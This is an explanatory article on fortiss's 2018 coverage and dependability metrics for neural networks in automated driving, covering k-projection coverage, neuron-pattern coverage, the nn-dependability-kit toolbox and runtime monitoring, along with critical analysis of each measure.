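# fortiss's dependability metrics and test coverage for neural networks

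## Why neural networks in cars needed new test measures (before May 2018)

In 2018 researchers at fortiss, the Bavarian state research institute in Munich, proposed ways to measure how thoroughly engineers had trained and tested a neural network for automated driving. Some measures count the driving situations in a data set, and others record how the network reacts to the data. The researchers meant the measures to serve as evidence for safety assessors, who had established measures for ordinary software but few that suited neural networks.

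A neural network is a function that a computer fits to examples, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that somebody wrote down. The network consists of layers of small computing units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. Training sets the weights. By 2018 the most popular activation function was ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives a small example in which the input (0, 1) produces the sums 1, −2 and 1 in a layer of three neurons, so the first and third neurons are on and the second is off. A different input can produce a different on-off pattern. A network that detects pedestrians may have millions of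 neurons, and nobody can tell from its weights what it will do with a new image.

### What an assessor asks for

A manufacturer that wants to use such a component in a car needs a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In 2018 the main standard behind that argument was ISO 26262, which deals with hazards from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018) describes how engineers applying the standard rate each hazard by how often the car is likely to meet it, how well a driver could control it and how severe the harm could be. These ratings determine a safety integrity level from A to D, with D demanding the most rigorous development and testing. The edition then in use covered series-production passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg, and a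 second edition for trucks, buses and motorcycles was about to appear. In DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, level A is the most critical.

Neither document was written with trained networks in mind. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) reviewed the 34 techniques that the standard lists for individual software units and found that about 40% did not apply to machine learning at all. A rule against reusing variable names, for instance, has no counterpart in a network. They saw a deeper conflict with the standard's assumption that engineers first specify completely what a component must do and then check it against that specification. Nobody can write a complete specification for recognising a pedestrian, so a training set takes its place, and that is always incomplete too. Salay and his co-authors suggested that coverage could serve as a surrogate for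 completeness, as it already did in software testing.

Test coverage is the share of items on a list that the tests have reached. The items may be requirements, lines of code or kinds of input. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a NASA guide for aviation engineers, stresses that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing, and that it helps people judge when they have tested enough. An equivalence class is a group of inputs that the tester expects the system to treat alike, so that a few can stand for all. ISO 26262 highly recommends analysing such classes when deriving tests, and *Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka, 2018) starts from that recommendation.

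The toolbox paper *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018) describes photos from the A9 motorway near Munich by five features: weather (cloudy, rainy or sunny), time (day or night), the car's lane (inner or outer), the course of the road (straight, left bend or right bend) and the surface (dry or wet). That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 72 classes. Six photos from six different classes give a coverage of 6/72, or 8.3%. Full coverage would take another 66 photos, ignoring the fact that some combinations, such as a sunny night, can't occur. But a realistic description can easily have 40 features, and even with only two values per feature, that makes 2^40 classes, about 1.1 trillion.

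### MC/DC and the trouble with networks

Structural coverage measures how much of a program's internal structure the tests have exercised. Aviation engineers want it because tests derived from requirements may never run some of the code, and those tests cannot rule out that this code performs functions nobody required.

The strictest form of test coverage that DO-178C requires is modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC. A decision is a true-or-false expression, such as "A or B", and A and B are its conditions. MC/DC requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough for "A or B", because the outcome is false when both conditions are false and becomes true when only A or only B is made true. A decision with n conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests, while trying every combination takes 2^n. Hayhurst and colleagues reported avionics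 code with more than 36 conditions in a single expression. For 36 conditions, MC/DC can need as few as 37 tests, while trying every combination at 100 tests a second would take almost 22 years.

DO-178B required MC/DC only for level A software, as their tutorial explains, and DO-178C kept that requirement. ISO 26262 also lists MC/DC, along with two weaker measures, statement coverage and branch coverage. If coverage is insufficient, engineers can give a rationale instead of adding tests, under a rule that *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) reproduces in its clause-by-clause review.

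Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, argued that MC/DC fails on neural networks in one of two ways, depending on the activation function. A network with a smooth function such as the arctangent contains no if-then-else, so any single test satisfies the criterion. The May 2018 paper makes the same point about tanh, another smooth function. With ReLU, every neuron is an if-then-else, so the number of possible branchings doubles with each added neuron, reaching 1,024 with ten neurons and more than 10^30 with a hundred.

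The point about smooth functions is hard to dispute, but the point about ReLU is less precise. MC/DC applies to each decision separately, and a ReLU neuron is a decision with only one condition (is the sum negative?). Tests that switch each neuron on once and off once would meet the criterion as written, and their number need not grow exponentially. The exponential figure comes from counting the joint patterns of all neurons, which is closer to covering every path through a program. The practical conclusion still holds, because MC/DC checks very little about a network if each neuron is tested separately, and requires more tests than anyone could finish if every joint pattern must be covered.

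Sun and colleagues looked for something in between. They treated a neuron, or a group of neurons, as a decision and the neurons feeding it from the previous layer as its conditions. In the version closest to MC/DC, two tests cover a pair of neurons if, between the tests, the earlier neuron switches state, the others in its layer do not, and the later neuron also switches. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka called this work complementary to theirs but doubted its direct benefit for safety. Engineers cannot dictate what an individual neuron will represent after training and can only investigate it afterwards, so it is hard to translate a list of covered neurons into a statement about traffic.

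### Neuron coverage

The best-known alternative was neuron coverage, which Pei, Cao and colleagues introduced in *DeepXplore* (2017). They had noticed that for most of the networks they tested, one randomly picked input ran 100% of the program code but activated fewer than 10% of the neurons. Code coverage does not measure what a network has learned, which is stored in its weights. Neuron coverage is the number of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one test input, divided by the total number of neurons. In their illustration, a toy network with eight neurons sorts pictures into cars and faces. A picture of a red car activates five of the eight neurons, so the coverage is 62.5%.

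Their tool searched for inputs that would both activate new neurons and make several networks with the same task disagree. It found thousands of errors in 15 networks. One steering network correctly turned left at a bend but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same picture. A tester with a list like the one for the A9 would have put both pictures in the same equivalence class. These errors are weaker evidence for neuron coverage than they first appear, because the search also rewarded disagreement. Pei and colleagues warned that high neuron coverage alone may not induce many errors.

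Cheng, Nührenberg and colleagues in the fortiss group rejected the simple form of neuron coverage in *Towards Dependability Metrics for Neural Networks* (2018), arguing that a single neuron's activation usually has no strong connection with the whole network's result. Sun and colleagues made the more practical objection that a few training inputs can bring neuron coverage to 100%. Most experiments on whether the measure helps find faults came later.

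Counting single neurons can miss errors caused by combinations of neurons, as an example in the DeepXplore paper shows. Suppose a network mistakes a clown for a car because its neurons for "nose" and "red" are active together. A test with an ordinary face will activate the first neuron and a test with a red car will activate the second, so both will count as covered even though no test has activated them together.

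### Testing combinations

Software testers already had a method for faults of this sort. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gave the example of a program that fails only when the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. Tests that vary one setting at a time can miss the fault, and testing every combination is impractical. Combinatorial testing instead covers every pair of values, or every triple, which takes fewer tests because each test contains many pairs. For example, 20 settings with five values each allow 5^20 combinations, about 95 trillion, but as few as 45 tests can cover all the pairs, according to the reference chapter *Combinatorial Testing*.

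This only makes sense if faults seldom depend on many settings together, and there is good evidence of that for ordinary software. In one NASA application, a single value triggered 67% of the failures, combinations of up to two values accounted for 93%, and combinations of up to three for 98%. Across the domains that the institute examined, no failure required a combination of more than six values. However, Kuhn and colleagues warned that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of the bugs or more, and they considered it insufficient for mission-critical software.

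Applying the method to neural networks leaves that gap and adds another. A program has a definite list of settings, but a camera image consists of pixels, so people must first decide which features of the scene to label. Covering every pair of labels may not expose a failure caused by something nobody labelled. The fortiss group later adapted the idea to driving conditions as k-projection coverage, adding weights for important conditions and rules to exclude impossible combinations.

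### The fortiss group and its first attempt

Five people wrote the papers of May and June 2018 that introduced the new measures. Chih-Hong Cheng, the lead author, worked at fortiss, as did Chung-Hao Huang, Georg Nührenberg and Harald Ruess. Hirotoshi Yasuoka worked at DENSO, a Japanese supplier of car parts. Industry also paid for some of the research. By June 2019 Cheng and colleagues were acknowledging joint projects with DENSO (*Dependable AI for automotive systems*) and Audi (*Audi Verifiable AI*), as well as a grant from the Chinese Academy of Sciences. DENSO and Audi had their own interest in evidence that an assessor would accept.

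Cheng, Nührenberg and Ruess had first tried a different route. Their 2017 paper with five other colleagues, the one with the argument about MC/DC, was a two-page contribution to DATE, a European conference on electronic design and testing, where Cheng and colleagues presented it in Dresden in March 2018. It adapts the ideas of understandability, correctness and validity from existing certification practice:

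- To make ordinary software understandable, engineers trace each requirement to the code that fulfils it. For a network, the group proposed to trace individual neurons to the features that activate them.
- To show correctness, engineers run tests and measure coverage. The group dropped MC/DC and put formal analysis in its place, meaning a mathematical proof that the network obeys a stated rule for every input in a given range.
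- Validity means that the specification describes the right system. Since the training data now form part of the specification, the group wanted engineers to check the data too, for example to make sure that they contain no risky driving.

They tried this on a network that suggests manoeuvres on a highway. Its 84 inputs describe the car's speed profile, the nearest vehicles and the state of the road, and it outputs a probability distribution over sideways speeds and forward accelerations. The safety rule was that the network must never suggest a large leftward speed when another vehicle is on the left. The group checked that the training data contained no such behaviour, then translated each trained network into linear constraints, some with whole-number variables, and used a solver to find the highest leftward speed the network could suggest in that situation.

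| Network (layers × neurons per layer) | Highest leftward speed with a vehicle on the left | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 × 10 | 0.69 m/s | 5 seconds |
| 4 × 20 | 0.47 m/s | 9 minutes |
| 4 × 25 | 2.11 m/s | 28 seconds |
| 4 × 40 | 1.96 m/s | 11 minutes |
| 4 × 50 | 1.73 m/s | 3.7 hours |
| 4 × 60 | no maximum before the time limit; proof that it never exceeds 3 m/s | 3.1 hours for the proof |

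Although all the networks had learned from the same clean data, their worst cases differed more than fourfold and, to the group's surprise, not all of them satisfied the safety rule. Random test drives might well have missed the difference, so the result supports using formal proof when the rule can be stated and the network is small. But the method soon reaches its limits, as the solver could not find the maximum for the largest network, which has 240 neurons in four layers, in the time allowed. Cheng and colleagues also reported that the available techniques for interpreting neurons made the networks only partly understandable.

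In September 2017 the group had recommended formal analysis because testing was reaching its limits. By May 2018 Cheng had returned to testing. Cheng, Huang and Yasuoka wrote that formal verification did not scale and lacked specifications to verify, and that testing remained "the most plausible approach" from a certifier's perspective. They proposed measuring coverage over the driving conditions in the data instead of the branches inside the network.

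## Counting covered scenarios and neuron patterns (May and June 2018)

k-projection coverage is the share of required data points that a data set supplies across every combination of values of any k operating conditions. An operating condition is one labelled feature of a driving situation, such as the weather, with a fixed list of possible values. A scenario is one choice of value for every operating condition, such as rainy, curved road, night. Cheng and colleagues made the measure public in May 2018 and presented it that October at ATVA, a conference on automated verification, in Los Angeles. In June they applied the same way of counting to the on-off patterns of neurons.

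### How the count works

Each image is first labeled with one value for every operating condition, so it belongs to exactly one scenario. The tester picks a small number k and makes a table for every set of k conditions. For k = 2 and the conditions weather, time and road, there are three tables: weather with time, weather with road, and time with road. Each cell is one combination of values, such as rain at night, and every image falls into one cell of each table. The term "projection" refers to leaving out the other conditions, as the table for weather and time leaves out the road.

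Each cell requires a certain number of data points. Experts give every value a whole-number weight, and the requirement for a cell is the product of the weights of its values (the definition also allows the sum or the maximum). If rain has weight 3 and night has weight 2, the data set needs six images of rainy nights. Images beyond the requirement add nothing, so a thousand pictures of sunny days can't make up for missing rainy nights. Experts can also write rules that exclude impossible combinations, and the cells for those combinations drop out of the total. In words, the formula is:

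k-projection coverage = (data points in each cell, counted only up to the cell's requirement, added up over all cells of all tables) ÷ (the requirements of all possible cells, added up over all tables)

Cheng and colleagues worked through an example with six data points and three conditions, each with the values 0, 1 and 2. Three points have the labels (2, 0, 2), two have (1, 1, 1) and one has (0, 2, 0). Every value has weight 2. For k = 1, each condition has a table that requires two points for each of its three values, or six in total. Three points have the value 2 for the first condition, but only two of them count. Both points with the value 1 and the one with the value 0 also count, for a total of five out of six. The other two conditions give the same result, so the coverage is 15/18. For k = 2, each table covers two conditions and has nine cells, one for each combination of values,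 that require 2 × 2 = 4 points each. No cell has more than four points, so all six points count in each table, and the coverage is 18/108.

| k | Tables | Cells per table | Points required per cell | Total required | Points that count | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 108 | 18 | 17% |
| 3 | 1 | 27 | 8 | 216 | 6 | 3% |

With only three conditions, k = 3 means counting whole scenarios. If every weight were 1, the same six points would reach 100% coverage for k = 1 and 33% for k = 2. An assessor can therefore learn little from a coverage figure without k and the weights, which Cheng and colleagues left to domain experts or authorities.

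*Combinatorial Coverage Measurement Concepts and Applications*, by Kuhn, Dominguez Mendoza and colleagues, had already defined the same count for ordinary software in 2013, with all weights equal to 1. They developed their measures to find out what existing tests of spacecraft software covered. One system had more than 7,000 tests, which contained every combination of values for 82% of the pairs of variables, although nobody had designed them to cover combinations. Cheng and colleagues said that weights and constraints set their work apart from classic combinatorial testing. But the 2013 measure also left out impossible combinations, so only the weights were new in the count itself.

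Similar measures are still in use. *WM-Cov* (2026), a method for judging tests in simulated driving, combines coverage of single features with coverage of selected pairs. Its weights determine how much each feature contributes to the final score, whereas a higher weight in k-projection coverage means engineers must collect more data.

### How many images it takes

Counting pairs or triples of conditions leaves far fewer cases to cover than counting whole scenarios. With 20 operating conditions of three values each, there are 3^20 = 3,486,784,401 scenarios. The 20 conditions form 190 pairs with nine cells each, which makes 1,710 pair cells, and 1,140 triples with 27 cells each, which makes 30,780 triple cells. The May paper gives 10,260 for triples, which is what multiplying by 9 instead of 27 would give. More generally, covering every group of k conditions out of n never takes more than C(n,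 k) × v^k × w^k data points, where C(n, k) is the number of such groups, each condition has at most v values, and weights are at most w. For a constant k, this bound grows like a power of n, while the number of scenarios grows exponentially.

The true minimum is lower still, because one image fills a cell in every table at once. *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) starts from an exact formula for conditions with only two values. N tests can cover all pairs of up to C(N − 1, N/2) conditions, with N/2 rounded up, so six tests are enough for ten conditions and nine for up to 56. A road description with 40 two-valued conditions has over a trillion scenarios, but nine well-chosen images would give full pair coverage, provided that every weight is 1 and no combination is impossible.

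That saving is large, but it also means that 100% pair coverage can be very easy to reach. Higher weights increase the number of images needed, but not the number of different scenarios. If every value had weight 10, each pair cell would need 100 images, but 100 images of each of the same nine scenarios would be enough. The definition doesn't require the images in a cell to differ much from one another, so consecutive frames of one video count as separate data points.

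### What is hard to compute

Cheng and colleagues also showed that calculating the exact share of all scenarios that a data set covers is #P-hard, which means at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. The difficulty is in counting the possible scenarios, which form the denominator. This takes a simple multiplication unless rules exclude some combinations of conditions, in which case only the scenarios that obey all the rules must be counted. If every condition has two values, this is the same task as counting the true-false assignments that satisfy a logical formula, a standard #P-hard problem.

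A small, constant k avoids that count. Each cell needs only a satisfiability check, which determines whether at least one permitted scenario falls into it, meaning that all the rules can hold at once with those k values. The number of cells, and therefore of checks, grows only polynomially. For 20 conditions with three values each, pair coverage takes at most 1,710 checks. The May paper places the whole computation in NP, the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can verify a "yes" in polynomial time. Strictly speaking, that describes each check and not the calculation of the coverage figure. Without rules, every cell is possible and the calculation takes polynomial time.

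Engineers completing a data set want to add as few scenarios as possible. For k = 1 without rules, this is easy. The algorithm builds each new scenario by choosing, for each condition, any value that still lacks data points, and repeats this until nothing is missing. Because the conditions don't affect one another, this adds the minimum number of scenarios, which equals the number of points missing from the worst-covered condition. For example, the data points (0, 0, 1, 1), (1, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 0, 0, 1) never show the second condition with the value 1, so adding (0, 1, 0, 0) completes the set.

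For k = 3, deciding whether one new data point can raise the coverage by a given amount is NP-hard, even without rules. This means that a polynomial-time method for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The proof starts from 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables satisfies all its clauses. An example of a clause is "A or not B or C", which fails only when A is false, B is true and C is false.

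To translate a formula into a coverage problem, Cheng and colleagues turned each variable into a condition with the values 0 for false, 1 for true and 2 as a filler. The filler has weight zero, so cells that contain it never count. For each clause they added one data point with the three values that make the clause fail (A = 0, B = 1 and C = 0 in the example) and the filler everywhere else. The occupied cells that count are then exactly the combinations that break a clause. With n variables there are C(n, 3) tables, and a new data point can gain at most one cell in each. To gain a cell in every table, it must avoid the filler and break no clause, so its values satisfy the formula. Conversely, any solution of the formula gives such a data point. A fast way to tell whether the maximum gain is possible would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

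The introduction to the May paper also calls finding the smallest completing set for k = 3 NP-complete, but the proof concerns only the gain from one added point. Research on combinatorial testing suggests that finding smallest sets is also hard. Kampel and Simos (2019) reported in *A survey on the state of the art of complexity problems* that nobody knows an efficient general method for constructing the smallest set of tests that covers all combinations of a given size. According to Serra and colleagues, even for pairs of on-off conditions, the problem goes from easy to NP-hard once some pairs are impossible. Driving conditions will often include impossible pairs.

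NP-hard problems don't necessarily take exponential time to solve. In October 2026 OpenAI published an algorithm that solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time, as Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). But the algorithm is still far from polynomial, so there is good reason to use a general-purpose solver to search for the next scenario.

### Choosing the next scenario

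Cheng and colleagues expressed this search as a 0-1 integer programming problem, in which a solver sets each variable to 0 or 1 to maximise a sum under linear constraints. Each value of each condition has a variable that is 1 if the new scenario has that value. The variables for each condition must add up to 1, so the solver chooses exactly one kind of weather, one kind of road and so on.

Every cell that still lacks data points gets a variable as well, which should be 1 only if the new scenario falls into that cell. Suppose that the cell "rain, night" is short of images. The constraint is:

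0 ≤ rain + night − 2 × cell ≤ 1

If the solver chooses both rain and night, their sum is 2, and the cell variable must be 1 to keep the result from exceeding 1. If it chooses only one or neither, the cell variable must be 0, because the result would otherwise be negative. The solver maximises the sum of all the cell variables to find the scenario that fills the most gaps. Rules about impossible combinations become further constraints, such as "not sunny at night", which Cheng and colleagues later wrote as sunny + night ≤ 1 in their toolkit.

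The procedure repeatedly adds the best scenario and updates the tables until every cell is filled. Taking the largest gain at each step doesn't guarantee the fewest scenarios overall, since two scenarios with smaller individual gains may complement each other better. The sum also counts all unfilled cells equally, regardless of their weights. Cheng and colleagues listed both points as future work, proposing that the solver return several scenarios at once and favour those with higher weights.

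### The simulator prototype

To try this out, they built a prototype for a camera-based detector of vehicles ahead. It used IBM's CPLEX solver to choose scenarios and CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to turn them into images. An add-on for CARLA set the weather, the road situation and the camera angle, ran the simulation and took a picture from the simulated car. The add-on could also output a map of the objects in the scene, from which Nvidia's image generator Pix2PixHD produced a more realistic picture.

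The published example has six operating conditions:

- weather (sunny, cloudy or rainy)
- course of the road (straight or curved)
- number of lanes on the car's side (one or two)
- the car's current lane (first or second)
- vehicle ahead (yes or no)
- oncoming vehicle (yes or no)

These make 3 × 2^5 = 96 scenarios. A car can't drive in the second lane of a one-lane road, which rules out 24 and leaves 72. The 15 pairs of conditions have 70 combinations of values, and the same rule removes one. Cheng and colleagues set all weights to 1 and started with five randomly captured images. The prototype generated six more, one at a time, and the 11 images together covered all 69 remaining combinations.

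Eleven images can represent at most 11 of the 72 permitted scenarios, or 15%, so at least 61 scenarios had no image. Eleven images also cannot cover every combination of three conditions. Weather, vehicle ahead and oncoming vehicle have 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations, so at least one of them was missing, and the same applies to eight other sets of weather and two more conditions. A detector might overlook the car ahead only in rain with an oncoming vehicle. The data set could contain rain with a car ahead, rain with an oncoming vehicle, and both vehicles in sunshine, yet have no image of the situation in which the detector fails.

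Combinatorial testing assumes that most failures depend on very few factors, as *TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing deep learning systems, points out. The CARLA example could not test this assumption, because Cheng and colleagues measured how coverage rose with each new image, not how many errors the images exposed in a detector. They presented the example as a demonstration of technical feasibility, and it supports that claim. To find out whether better coverage also reveals more faults, researchers have to run the system and count its failures, as *M³-Test* (2026) does with systems that answer questions about pictures.

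### From driving conditions to neurons

The labels describe what people consider important in a scene, but a network may respond to different features. In June 2018 Cheng and colleagues therefore proposed counting patterns inside the network as well. They reasoned that a ReLU neuron that is on has detected some feature, and that neurons in layers close to the output detect high-level features. A combination of neurons that are on and off would then describe a situation without relying on human labels.

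A layer with 256 neurons has 2^256 possible patterns, a number with 78 digits, so the group again settled for small combinations. Neuron k-activation coverage is the share of on-off patterns of any k neurons in one layer that a data set has produced. For a layer with c neurons, the formula is:

neuron k-activation coverage = (patterns of k neurons that occurred) ÷ (C(c, k) × 2^k)

A layer of 256 neurons has 32,640 pairs with four on-off patterns each, so the denominator for pairs is 130,560. For triples it is about 22 million. Suppose a layer has three neurons, and an input turns the first and third on and leaves the second off. The three pairs have four patterns each, and the input produces one pattern per pair, so the coverage is 3/12. Any single input gives 25% coverage for pairs (k = 2), whatever the size of the layer.

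For k = 1, the measure is a version of neuron coverage for a single layer, though the figures can differ. Neuron coverage counts only neurons that some input has switched on, while full 1-activation coverage requires every neuron to have been on at least once and off at least once. One input that activates five of a layer's eight neurons gives a neuron coverage of 62.5%. Its 1-activation coverage is 50%, as it is for any single input. With k = 2, the measure can also reveal the gap in DeepXplore's clown example. If the neurons for "nose" and "red" are in the same layer, the pattern with both on stays uncovered until some input produces it.

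The analogy with driving conditions is weaker for impossible combinations. Experts know that a one-lane road has no second lane, but nobody can tell by looking at a network which patterns it can never produce. For example, two neurons may always switch on together, which rules out any pattern with only one of them on. The formula has no weights and no rule for excluding impossible patterns. Because it counts those patterns, full coverage may be impossible, and a missing pattern may mean either that the data have a gap or that no input can produce it.

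Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018) proposed a similar idea and a tool called DeepCT in *Combinatorial Testing for Deep Learning Systems*, published the same month. Their dense coverage is the same count as neuron k-activation coverage. Their sparse coverage is stricter, because a group of neurons counts only if the tests have produced all of its patterns. In their example, four inputs produce the patterns 0000, 0101, 1010 and 1111 in a layer of four neurons. The first and third neurons always agree, as do the second and fourth, so the inputs produce 20 of the 24 pair patterns (83% dense coverage) and complete four of the six pairs (67% sparse coverage).

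Ma and colleagues counted errors, which the fortiss group had not done in its CARLA example. They took two small pre-trained networks for recognising handwritten digits and looked for adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that a network misclassifies. They first made 10,000 random variations of each of 1,000 images and found errors near 266 of the images. From the other 734 they picked 50 and used DeepCT to generate variations intended to produce the missing pair patterns. DeepCT found adversarial examples for all 50 images in both networks. In the smaller network, which had three hidden layers, it raised sparse pair coverage to 94%, compared with 2% for random variations. About 10% of the images it generated for that network were adversarial.

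These results don't show that coverage made the difference. Ma and colleagues had chosen images for which random variation had found nothing, so its failure on those 50 was expected. DeepCT also used a linear programming solver to search for the smallest change to an image that would produce a given pattern, and such a search may find adversarial examples whatever the target patterns. A fairer comparison would have run the same solver with other targets. Ma and colleagues doubted that the solver could handle networks of practical size.

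## The dependability metrics, the toolkit and its trials (June 2018 to 2020)

Neuron k-activation coverage was one of eight metrics in the June 2018 paper, which Cheng and colleagues presented that October at MEMOCODE, a conference on formal methods, in Beijing. With these metrics, Cheng and colleagues wanted to measure four attributes of a dependable network, abbreviated as RICC:

- robustness: the network withstands distorted or deliberately manipulated inputs
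- interpretability: people can understand important aspects of what it has learned
- completeness: the training data cover the important scenarios
- correctness: the network does its task without errors

| Metric | Attributes | Better value |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario coverage (k-projection coverage with k = 2) | completeness, correctness | higher |
| Neuron k-activation coverage | completeness, correctness | higher |
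| Neuron activation pattern | robustness, interpretability, completeness | lower |
| Adversarial confidence loss | robustness, correctness | closer to zero |
| Performance by scenario | completeness, correctness | depends on the performance measure |
| Interpretation precision | interpretability, correctness | higher |
| Occlusion sensitivity | robustness, interpretability | lower |
| Severity-weighted confusion | correctness | lower |

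Cheng and colleagues called this set complete in their introduction, which can mean little more than that every attribute has at least two metrics. In their outlook, they still described a "complete and validated set" as the ultimate goal. They also gave no pass thresholds, so an assessor can't tell whether an interpretation precision of 0.8 is good enough.

### The six metrics that don't count coverage

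The neuron activation pattern metric checks whether images of the same scenario activate a similar number of neurons, as they should. An engineer picks a layer and groups the images by how many of its neurons they activate. The metric is the share of images outside the largest group and its immediate neighbours. Suppose that a layer has 100 neurons, each group spans ten, and the largest group of rainy-night images activates 30 to 40. If 8 out of 100 images activate fewer than 20 or more than 50, the metric is 8%, and the engineer should find out what is unusual about those eight. Even at 0%, the network may react differently to different images, because two images can each activate 35 neurons with none in common. The metric is also always 0% if there are only two groups, because every image is then in the largest group or next to it.

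Adversarial confidence loss measures how much small changes to an image reduce the network's confidence (the probability it assigns to an answer). Engineers list changes such as rotation, distortion and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that does the most harm. Only the most damaging change counts for each image, and the metric is the average over all images. In the published example, FGSM did more damage to a picture of a car than two other changes, lowering the network's confidence from 0.91 to 0.69, so the picture contributes −0.22. A result near zero applies only to the listed changes, and an unlisted one may be far worse. The average can also hide rare failures. If 99 images lose nothing and one loses 0.9, the result is −0.009.

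Cheng and colleagues only outlined how to measure performance by scenario. Engineers can calculate accuracy, or the mean time between failures, for each scenario separately, which would expose a detector that works by day and fails at night. However, many scenarios will have only a few images, and a network that is wrong a quarter of the time still has a 6% chance of getting ten images out of ten right. Alternatively, engineers can reduce the overall figure in proportion to the missing scenarios. With 50% scenario coverage, an accuracy of 96% becomes 48%. This adjustment penalises gaps in the data, but it doesn't predict how the network would perform in the missing scenarios.

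Interpretation precision and occlusion sensitivity come from the same experiment. A program covers one small patch of the image at a time, across the whole image, and records the network's confidence in the correct answer each time. Positions where the confidence falls below a chosen threshold are "hot". The illustration has nine hot positions, five of them on a pedestrian who takes up 30 positions. The interpretation precision is 5/9, the share of hot positions that are on the pedestrian. The occlusion sensitivity is 5/30, the share of the pedestrian's positions that are hot.

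In a real street scene, the network recognised a red car mostly by the car itself but relied heavily on the surroundings to recognise a person in front of the car. Adding pictures of people in other surroundings might correct that. Engineers need to read the two metrics together. If all nine hot positions were in the background, the occlusion sensitivity would be 0/30, the best possible value, even though the network depended entirely on the background. A network could also have a perfect interpretation precision of 9/9 and still miss anyone whose head is behind a signpost. If no small patch could confuse the network, there would be no hot positions and the interpretation precision would be 0/0.

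Severity-weighted confusion gives more weight to more dangerous errors. Cheng and colleagues gave four plus signs to mistaking a pedestrian for background, three to mistaking a vehicle for background, two to mistaking a pedestrian for a vehicle, and one to each remaining error. They didn't assign numbers to the plus signs, although the result depends on those numbers. If each plus sign counts as one point, overlooking a pedestrian is as bad as seeing four vehicles that aren't there. A network can therefore get a good score despite overlooking pedestrians, as long as it makes few other errors.

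### From metrics to a safety case

A metric counts as evidence for certification only if it supports a specific safety claim. To connect metrics to such claims, Cheng and colleagues released nn-dependability-kit, an open-source toolbox, in late 2018. It computes some of the metrics, suggests new test cases, formally verifies small networks and monitors networks in operation. Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg arranged these functions in a diagram using Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation for safety cases. In GSN, a goal is a claim, a strategy explains how smaller goals together establish a larger one, an assumption is a statement accepted without support, and a solution is an item of evidence.

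The top goal of the fortiss diagram is that the neural network functions correctly. This goal rests on the assumption that the hardware and software have no faults, which leaves only errors from the data and the training. The strategy is to ensure correctness in four phases: data preparation, training and validation, testing and generalisation, and operation.

The goals for data preparation include correct labels and data that cover all operating scenarios. k-projection coverage is used as evidence for the second goal. The six photos from the A9 motorway represent only 6 of the 72 scenarios but fill 32 of the 57 cells for pairs of conditions, or 56%. The solver's suggested next photo, taken on a cloudy night from the inner lane in a right bend on a dry road, would fill seven more cells, adding 7/57 to the coverage. Even full pair coverage would not show that the data cover all operating scenarios,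 because it can still leave most scenarios without a photo, and the count leaves out any condition that nobody labelled.

In training and validation, the network should give correct answers in the different scenarios, and engineers should understand how it reaches them. If the network detects objects in images, interpretation precision is one piece of evidence that they do.

During testing, the network should also cope with known disturbances such as haze. The toolkit measures this with perturbation loss, its version of adversarial confidence loss. Cheng and colleagues tried seven disturbances on a German traffic sign that marks the end of a no-overtaking zone. With Gaussian noise, which adds random variation to the pixels, the network's confidence in the correct sign fell from 100% to 16.6%, and it chose a different sign. Over the whole data set, haze and fog caused almost no loss, but FGSM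 and snow caused enough that they recommended improvements. An engineer can respond by, for example, adding snowy images to the training data.

Formal verification can add evidence in the testing phase if engineers can state what they know about the task as an exact rule. For example, a network that selects the car ahead from up to ten detected vehicles must never select the ninth or tenth if the camera has detected only eight. Large networks are too complex for a complete proof, so Cheng and colleagues advise users to verify only the last few layers. If the proof fails for arbitrary inputs to those layers, users can limit it to the range of values that the training data produced, such as −0.1 to 0.6 for a particular neuron. The proof then holds only while the values stay within that range, which a monitor can check on the road.

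Once a network is in use, there are no correct answers to check its outputs against, and its confidence is not a reliable guide to whether they are right. In *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023) gave 10,000 pictures of clothes to a network trained only on handwritten digits. It classified about 4,000 of them as digits with a probability of at least 0.95. The toolkit therefore includes a runtime monitor, described in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka, 2018). After training, a program runs the training images through the network again and records which neurons in a late layer are on or off for each image the network classifies correctly. The monitor warns when a new image's pattern differs from every stored pattern for the predicted class in more than a set number of neurons.

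The permitted difference affects both how many errors the monitor catches and how many of its warnings are false alarms. In a test on handwritten digits, the network misread 1.19% of the images. A monitor that required an exact match flagged 7.66% of the images, and the network had misread 10.70% of those. The monitor thus caught about 69% of the errors, but most of its warnings were false alarms. A monitor that allowed a difference of two neurons flagged only 0.6% of the images. The network had misread 31.66% of those, but this monitor caught only about 16% of the errors. The absence of a warning is therefore weak evidence that an answer is correct.

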